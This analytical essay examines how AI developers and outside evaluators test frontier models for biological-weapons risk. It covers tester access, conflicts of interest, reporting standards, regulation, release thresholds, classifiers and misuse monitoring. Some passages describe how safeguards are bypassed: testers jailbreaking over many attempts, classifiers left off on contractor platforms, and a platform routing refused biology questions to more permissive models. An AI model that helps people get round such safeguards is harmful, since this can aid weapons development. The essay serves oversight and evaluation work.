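The account testers use can also affect the result. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. If OpenAI has flagged the testers' account, the product may refuse them more often than it would refuse an attacker with a new account. If it hasn't, they may get answers that a persistent attacker would soon stop receiving. Testing with both flagged and unflagged accounts would show how much the flag changes the results.

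A successful attack isn't always serious. If testers get through on their 200th attempt but the provider would have banned a real user after 20, monitoring might have prevented the attack. Testers should therefore report how many attempts they made, how long they took and how much expertise they needed. They should also have an expert check whether the answer is accurate, because BioTIER counts a wrong answer as a failure to refuse, just as it does an accurate one.

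## Who should run the tests, and how much should they publish?

SecureBio found the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI let it test a version with the classifiers switched off. A tester with an ordinary account would have seen the classifiers block every request and noticed nothing wrong. The choice of tester matters because testers differ in how much access they get and how free they are to report problems.

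### Developers, outside organisations and governments

The developer has by far the best access. Its staff can test the model throughout training, remove its safeguards and read the logs of how people use it. But the developer also makes money by releasing the model, and it employs the people who run the tests. This conflict of interest can affect the results even if the testers are honest. Every evaluation involves many small choices about prompts, budgets, graders and cut-offs, and a team that hopes for a reassuring answer may stop looking once it has one.

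An outside organisation has less to gain than the developer from a model's release and may know more about biology. SecureBio, for example, has its own virologists and benchmarks, and can compare models from several companies. However, it depends on developers for access and sometimes for money. In some engagements it asks for funding to cover its costs, and in others it accepts none. The developer also still decides whether to release the model. OpenAI describes outside tests, including SecureBio's VCT, as a supplement to the evaluations it runs under its own safety framework.

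Government institutes don't need a developer's fees, and they can draw on classified knowledge about weapons. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its AI centre, CAISI, has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that remain unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. But a government that wants its companies to win the international AI competition may be reluctant to slow them down, and CAISI's agreements with developers also inform officials about that competition. Outsiders may also find it hard to judge the government's work. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release.

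The developer should probably do most of the testing, since only its staff have time to test many versions thoroughly, while outsiders repeat the tests on which the decision depends. A government institute is the natural choice for questions too sensitive to share with a private organisation.

### Three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much an outside organisation can do before a release:

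| Date in 2026 | Days since access | Event |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | 0 | SecureBio gets access |
| October 30 | 4 | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
| November 6 | 11 | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| November 13 | 18 | SecureBio delivers its final report to OpenAI |
| November 17 | 22 | OpenAI releases the model |
| December 2 | 37 | SecureBio publishes its findings |

In the 18 days before the final report, SecureBio ran five knowledge benchmarks, two agentic tests and BioTIER, and its virologists questioned the model by hand. It could do this because it had built the tests beforehand. Writing and checking a new test for an unexpected problem would have been much harder, especially if the problem appeared only in the updated versions of the model, which arrived a week before the report was due.

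A small paper trial could fit into such a window if the organisers had already recruited the participants and graders. The participants who wrote protocols in Anthropic's trial needed only 16 hours each, spread over a few days. A laboratory trial like Active Site's, which involved eight weeks of lab work, would take too long.

The preliminary findings were probably more useful than the final report. SecureBio delivered the final report on Friday, November 13, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. If SecureBio had first reported the missing refusals in the final report, OpenAI would have had to either repair the model and have it retested in three days or postpone the launch. Testers should therefore begin with the tests most likely to lead to a repair, usually safeguard tests, and report serious problems as soon as they find them.

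### The AEF-1 standard

SecureBio checked its assessment against AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI. SecureBio is a member and helped to write the standard. Evaluators complete a checklist to show whether they met its minimum conditions. As SecureBio applies them, the main ones are:

- **Access:** The evaluator asks for versions close to the one the public will get, as well as versions without safeguards, and discloses which it received.
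- **Conflicts of interest:** No payment depends on the results, and the developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator discloses its funding and other relevant interests.
- **Autonomy:** The evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the public report.
- **Transparency:** The evaluator publishes enough about its methods and results for readers to interpret them.
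- **Sensitive information:** The evaluator withholds hazardous or confidential material, but the developer cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable.

Evaluators don't always get such terms. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post, as METR stated at the top. Such a veto can keep unfavourable findings from readers, even if everything published is true. If evaluators announced every assessment before starting it, readers would at least notice when no report followed.

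Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 also has gaps. One checklist question is whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. In an assessment of Anthropic's AI research, the recorded answer was no even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. By comparison, the journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the competitor held.

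AEF-1 includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which should cover a job offer. But Bak-Coleman is right that a checklist should include questions about the conflicts people are most likely to overlook. Questions about recent employment and pending offers would be easy to add.

Future access is a harder problem, because a developer can decline to invite a critical evaluator back without giving a reason. More disclosure won't remove that pressure. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that continues after unflattering findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a separate body to provide accreditation and funding. Either proposal would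 help with funding, but an evaluator with secure funding still can't test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. Only a legal right of access, or a binding promise from the developer in advance, would remove that dependence.

### How much to publish

Readers need methods and numbers to check a claim about biological risk. Some of these details could help an attacker, but most are harmless. For example, a developer can state the number of questions, the version of the model and the experts' score without revealing any hazardous questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that covers what each test measures, how the testers ran it and how the result informed a decision.

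Developers used to leave out a lot of this information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 on any test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. Some caution about the more sensitive tests would be understandable, but it seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

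SecureBio withholds hazardous information that is in BioTIER's refusal set, so it doesn't publish what it thinks a model should refuse to reveal. It consults academics, civil society groups and governments about doubtful cases. When it redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions, though readers still have to trust SecureBio on that point. An advisory board authorised publication of Active Site's laboratory trial, so the researchers didn't have to make that decision alone.

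Keeping questions private also prevents developers from training a model on them. SecureBio keeps some of its questions entirely to itself and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. A much lower score on the held-out questions would suggest that a model had seen some of the others. But the comparison can miss small leaks. With 100 held-out questions and a score of about 60%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. SecureBio also gives developers only summary statistics, so that they can't work out which questions to train a model on.

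When an outside evaluator tests a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can ordinarily read the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot designed to prevent this. Google DeepMind's staff say that in the pilot, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the prompts would be particularly useful in biology, where a government might refuse to show a company questions based on classified knowledge.

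Delaying publication can also reduce the conflict. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants outside assessors to allow time to fix problems before publishing them. That is reasonable, because attackers can use a description of an unrepaired weakness. SecureBio published the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra about a month after reporting it, after OpenAI had supplied a repaired version. But without a deadline, a developer could delay an embarrassing report indefinitely. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum therefore calls for a time limit on redaction, and for developers to redact only to protect interests such as security, privacy and public safety.

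### Letting outsiders see the private evidence

Some evidence has to stay confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public transparency is therefore not enough, and that independent experts should examine non-public information on the public's behalf. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that could withstand attempts at deception.

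Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of this kind for the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5.1, although it had given third parties a near-final version to assess for several other risks. The outside reviewers of the public evidence strongly objected. Outside organisations had built some of Anthropic's biology tests and helped to run the crop-disease exercise, but building and running tests is different from judging whether the results as a whole justified the decision on CB-2. An independent opinion would have been especially valuable because the decision depended so much on how Anthropic interpreted the views of a few experts.

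At minimum, the reviewers wanted an outside assessor to see all the private data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They recommended following the example of SecureBio's review of a recent Risk Report, a document in which Anthropic sets out its case about the dangers of its models. Reviewing existing evidence avoids much of the work of new tests and can cover things that no test of a model would show. One Anthropic Risk Report, for instance, has sections on how people use the company's models and how the company deals with highly effective jailbreaks.

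METR's (2026) review of the section on AI automating research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how useful outside review can be. METR, which had access to some of Anthropic's private material, agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Among other problems, the survey Anthropic cited had too small a sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but its own tests and other evidence since the model's release persuaded it. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. Biology reviewers should also judge the argument separately from the conclusion, because a weak argument may lead to the wrong conclusion about the next model even if its conclusion about this one was right.

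Reviewers can also check incidents that outside testers would never discover, such as the one described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected conversations for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

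This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 missed very few dangerous conversations. An outside reviewer could read a random sample of 300 unflagged conversations, but even if all of them were harmless, up to about 1% of the unflagged conversations, or 1.3 million, could still be dangerous. The reviewer would learn more by planting known dangerous conversations and seeing how many Sonnet 5 flagged.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter goes further and calls for evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as senior staff who do comparable work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the day before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief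 executive, Sam Altman, had promised. None of the four specialises in biosecurity, so the pilot doesn't fill the gap that the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 complained about.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires published frameworks and incident reports, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws let developers write their own frameworks, so a company could run a weak biological test and still comply, as long as it followed its framework and described the results honestly.

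Illinois's SB 315 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 1, 2028, and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. But an auditor could confirm that a company ran the VCT exactly as promised without considering whether its scores still indicate anything useful about risk.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It addresses the quality of evaluations more directly than the state laws do. It also sets expectations for outside evaluators' access, but these are general enough that people can still disagree about how much access is appropriate. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about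 the qualifications and independence these evaluators should have.

American developers have also voluntarily committed to outside assessment, in an accord that the White House released on September 29, 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments or what independence requires. Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A company could meet the commitment by hiring a firm with no virologists to check a narrow set of controls.

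None of these rules specifies how many experts should rate a model's biological abilities, how much computation testers should allow or which result should stop a release. Writing particular tests into law would be a mistake, since the VCT lost most of its power to rule out danger within two years of publication. A more durable rule would require developers to give a qualified outsider the evidence behind each decision on biological risk, and to let that outsider publish a conclusion without the developer's approval.

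## How does a test result turn into less risk?

A developer can respond to a test result by strengthening the safeguards, restricting access, guarding the model's weights more closely, delaying the release or carrying on as planned. There are public cases of all of these except a delay:

| Decision | Public case |
|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025. |
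| Restricted access | Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public with almost all biology queries blocked. |
| Weight security | The stricter safeguards for Opus 4 included controls against theft of the weights. |
| Delayed release | No developer appears to have announced a delay because of a biological test result. |
| No change | Reflection rated Beam's effect on biological-weapons risk as "Limited" and published its weights. |

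Developers may have delayed launches without outsiders noticing. When a developer repairs a fault before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether the launch date moved.

### Anthropic's decisions on Opus 4 and Mythos 5

When Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy included a firm commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Since October 2024, Anthropic had also required an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Staff could therefore act because they couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached an earlier version of CB-1, without having to prove that it was dangerous.

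The result was a package called ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic says it included classifiers that block dangerous uses as they happen, more powerful classifiers that search for jailbreaks afterwards, and exemptions for some users. It also included security controls to stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights.

In the same month, on May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security part by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 had to withstand. It had previously excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. This is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights private, but if the thief publishes them, one theft gives everyone an unguarded model.

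After deciding to add safeguards, a developer also has to apply them everywhere, which Anthropic didn't do. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biology classifiers didn't run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access this way, and that the setting responsible had switched off logging as well as blocking. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 without having considered these platforms, and has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It thinks the gap is very unlikely to have caused real harm, but it now considers other gaps of this kind more likely. Testing a classifier's accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem, so developers also need to send known hazardous requests through every route to the model and check that they are blocked.

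The 2026 decisions concerned the harder threshold, CB-2. Anthropic (2026) revised its definition on May 26, shortly before releasing Mythos 5, "to better track the threat model of concern". The old wording covered a model that could "significantly help" threat actors make novel weapons, while the new wording requires that the model "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors but didn't cross CB-2. That conclusion would have been much harder to defend under the old wording.

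The new definition is clearer, since almost any good research tool helps a weapons team somewhat. Mowshowitz, in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. The timing is harder to defend, because a company that loosens a threshold just before a model might cross it will seem to have fitted the rule to the model, even if it had good reasons.

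The change probably made little difference to the safeguards on Mythos 5, because Anthropic applied the protections planned for CB-2 anyway. Those are ASL-3 protections extended to more kinds of biology, along with advice to policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early. Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole do much more at this threshold, so that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or steal it. Preventing this would probably take security at about level 4 of RAND's five levels. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic's Risk Reports have to discuss whether the company meets such standards. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's security for model weights is still at ASL-3, which doesn't cover attacks by nation states. If Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 crossed CB-2, it would probably have had to admit that it fell short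 of its own recommendation.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two biological thresholds that resemble Anthropic's. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human intervention. The main difference is when safeguards must be ready. OpenAI requires them before it deploys a High model and also requires them during development for a Critical one, which makes sense because somebody could steal or misuse a model before its release.

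Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 versions, sets a single threshold for uplift with these weapons. It also sets alert thresholds, which test results should reach first. These are meant to warn staff that a model could cross the uplift threshold before they next run the tests. The warning gives staff time to prepare, provided the tests can show how far the model is from the uplift threshold.

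None of the three companies has tied its biological thresholds to a particular test score. Each describes a level of danger in words, and its own staff decide whether the evidence shows that a model has reached it. The frameworks are therefore more alike in practice than one would expect from their labels, and all depend heavily on who makes that judgement.

### Should developers fix the trigger in advance?

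*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes a much stricter arrangement. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers are told about the dangerous capability and pause related work too. Nobody resumes until the model reaches agreed safety thresholds.

The main reason to fix a trigger beforehand is that people judge evidence differently when a launch depends on it. A team that has spent months on a model can usually find a reason why a bad score doesn't count. If the company has already said publicly which score leads to which action, it can't ignore the result without breaking a promise. Mowshowitz wants companies to stick to thresholds even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, and to accept some significant downsides. But Mowshowitz expects them to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems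 harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed one. That may have led to good decisions so far, but it only works if the company has good judgement and wants to use it.

The objection is that a fixed test goes out of date. Suppose that in 2023 a company had promised to add strong safeguards once a model beat the median virologist on a test like the VCT. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, would have met that condition. Yet more than a year later, novices in the Active Site trial gained little from much better models. Biologists would have faced strict safeguards on a model that probably posed little danger. The company would then have had to choose a new test, and that choice would have been open to the same pressures as an ordinary judgement.

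Anthropic adopted stricter rules and later dropped some of them. Its first policy required a safety buffer, so that the company would have warning before a model with six times as much effective computing power crossed a threshold. Anthropic later admitted that one set of tests hadn't been designed to establish this buffer, because nobody knew how to predict it with confidence. It also finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and said the delay had led to better work. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between tests to six months and replaced tests chosen in advance with the affirmative case. By July 2026 the policy was in its ninth version, the fifth that year.

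In the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors do. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a model under certain conditions, but the strongest commitments are tied to automated AI research, not to biology. A model could cross CB-2 without triggering the strongest commitments, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

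The objection to fixed tests is convincing, but a company can update its tests while keeping the required action and the burden of proof the same. It could also promise that any looser threshold will apply only to models it starts testing at least six months later. If Anthropic had made this promise, it could still have improved its definition of CB-2 in May 2026, but it would have had to judge Mythos 5 by the old one.

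### Getting safeguards ready

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits until tests show a model is already dangerous will start too late. Righetti, writing for METR, thinks the recent classifiers for biological and similar weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Righetti therefore distinguishes between when a developer should start building safeguards, so that they are ready in time, and when those safeguards have to work reliably.

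Suppose a classifier takes six months to build and a company releases a new model every two months. If the company starts building the classifier only when a test shows danger, it must either hold back three models or release them without adequate protection. Both options are bad for the company, which gives it a strong motive to doubt the test. The threshold for starting work on a safeguard should therefore be much lower than the threshold for requiring the finished one. It can also rest on weaker evidence, such as rising benchmark scores, because a false alarm only wastes some engineering work.

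Anthropic did roughly this before Opus 4. In October 2024 it published plans for four layers of protection: access controls, real-time classifiers, closer checks afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. When the uncertain result came seven months later, the company had safeguards it could switch on. A developer can act on "we can't rule it out" much more easily when it doesn't have to cancel the launch. According to the EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, OpenAI also gave early warning, announcing in June 2025 that it expected its next generation of models to reach its high-risk classification, and it treated ChatGPT agent as high-risk a month later.

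Early use also gives developers time to make a classifier block fewer harmless questions. By contrast, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad block because a more precise classifier wasn't ready.

gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* recommends intermediate warning levels for a related reason. If a company acts only when it is sure that a model has crossed a line, any uncertainty counts in favour of "not crossed". A warning level would let weaker evidence lead to a smaller step. This seems right, provided each level comes with a specific action. Otherwise a company could announce one warning after another and change nothing.

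### Which decisions can a developer take back?

After a bad test result, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall published weights. The main difference is how long a mistake lasts. Suppose a release adds the same small amount of risk every month. If the developer hosts the model and corrects the mistake after four months, the public bears four months of added risk. If the weights are public and the model stays useful to an attacker for five years, the public bears 60 months of added risk, or 15 times as much. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore demand much stronger evidence of safety beforehand, even if its model is no more capable than a hosted one.

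Safeguards trained into an open model don't change this much. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection says that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over many kinds of harm. That figure describes the model as released, but people who download the weights can retrain their copies, and Reflection can't repair those copies.

Hosting a model isn't fully reversible either. A company can't take back advice the model has already given to an attacker. If somebody steals the weights, the company also loses control of the model and can no longer reverse its decision, so weight security matters even for a company that never means to publish its weights.

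### What monitoring of real use adds

Tests before release involve people who pretend to be attackers or who have no harmful aim. Once a model is in use, the developer can look for real attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of biological work that the company's staff considered concerning. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of this kind.

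All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries. Two cases involved research that could make dangerous viruses more harmful, one involved a study of how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and two involved the design of toxins that could also lead to medicines.

Anthropic discovered the first case because a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The request alone might have been ordinary science, but the research would take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform giving dozens of life scientists access to its models from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. No benchmark or trial could have revealed who was asking or which institute they worked for.

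Another case gives some evidence that safeguards can reduce the help people get. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about work on a dangerous animal virus. All of the exchanges were with Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of research. Staff who read the messages estimated that Claude had given limited help, mostly with clerical work on data and study design. Their estimate concerns real work, but they had no control group, so they had to judge what the researcher would have managed alone.

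The classifiers did little in the other three cases. One person used Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis and experimental design. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, so the classifier let it through. The classifier also let most of the toxin work through, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons of mass harm. Anthropic concludes from such cases that vetted access is "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". A classifier often can't distinguish a dangerous project from a useful one from the request alone, and knowing who is asking would help. But vetting would have to cover more than qualifications, since everyone in these cases was a scientist and some worked at credible institutions.

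None of the five cases involved a novice trying to make a known weapon. This could mean that such people are rare, that the safeguards deterred them, or that Anthropic didn't detect them. Anthropic's staff chose the most notable cases they had found, so the number of cases doesn't show how common misuse is. If Anthropic describes ten cases next year, the increase could reflect more misuse or better detection. A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This count is more systematic but includes only activity that Anthropic could link to those institutions.

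Anthropic concluded that the cases are evidence of "significant dual-use research efforts" associated with states that routinely evade its controls, as quoted in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). It doesn't take them as a sign of imminent attacks. The cases are therefore more relevant to the skilled-team threat model than to the novice one.

### Has the risk fallen?

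Counting attacks can't show how much a test result reduces risk. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by a novel weapon. Mowshowitz reports its figures as a 1–10% chance that each threat actor makes a serious attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19, and a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody then releases it, on purpose or by accident. With about ten threat actors, the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Mowshowitz reports.

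Even the highest figure is only about 0.2% a year, and showing with 95% confidence that the risk was below that would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe. A safeguard that halved the risk would be well worth having, but nobody could tell from a record of attacks whether it had worked. Nobody could tell from the estimate either, because its highest figure is 400 times its lowest.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's figures are too low, particularly the chances of an attempt and of an accidental release. Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic itself cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. In the survey that Bettelheim and Owens describe, 70% of more than 100 national security experts said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three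 years. But the survey measures opinion, and experts' forecasts for the Active Site trial were much too high.

Barriers outside the model also make the estimate harder. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may have to get past the checks that companies make on DNA orders. Suppose a model raises a person's chance of getting a workable plan from 2% to 10%, and one in ten people with a plan gets past all the other barriers. The model then adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of success. If better screening cut that one in ten to one in 50, the same model would add only 0.16 points, although its test results would be identical. A developer that bases its estimate on outside barriers therefore has to check whether they are still in place, and whether its model also helps people get past them.

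Multiplying the steps can also mislead. Anthropic considers sustained use of a model more dangerous than a single conversation, which is probably true on average. Mowshowitz replies that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single conversation might solve. The other steps are no longer obstacles for that person, so the model's help could almost entirely determine whether they succeed.

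The evidence that safeguards block particular requests is stronger than the evidence that they prevent harm, because people who are blocked can look for help elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, 5% with a leading model and 3% with the next best one. A classifier on the leading model stops 90% of attackers from getting that model's help. If those people give up on AI, the average chance of success falls from 5% to 1.4%. If they all switch to the next best model, it falls only to 3.2%, which is half the reduction.

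This kind of switching has already happened. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the research platform in the first case, the operator returned within days. The developer then changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic could see this because the developer had used Claude to write much of the code. Normally a company sees only that a blocked user has stopped asking. Companies would have to compare records to find out whether such users gave up or went to a competitor.
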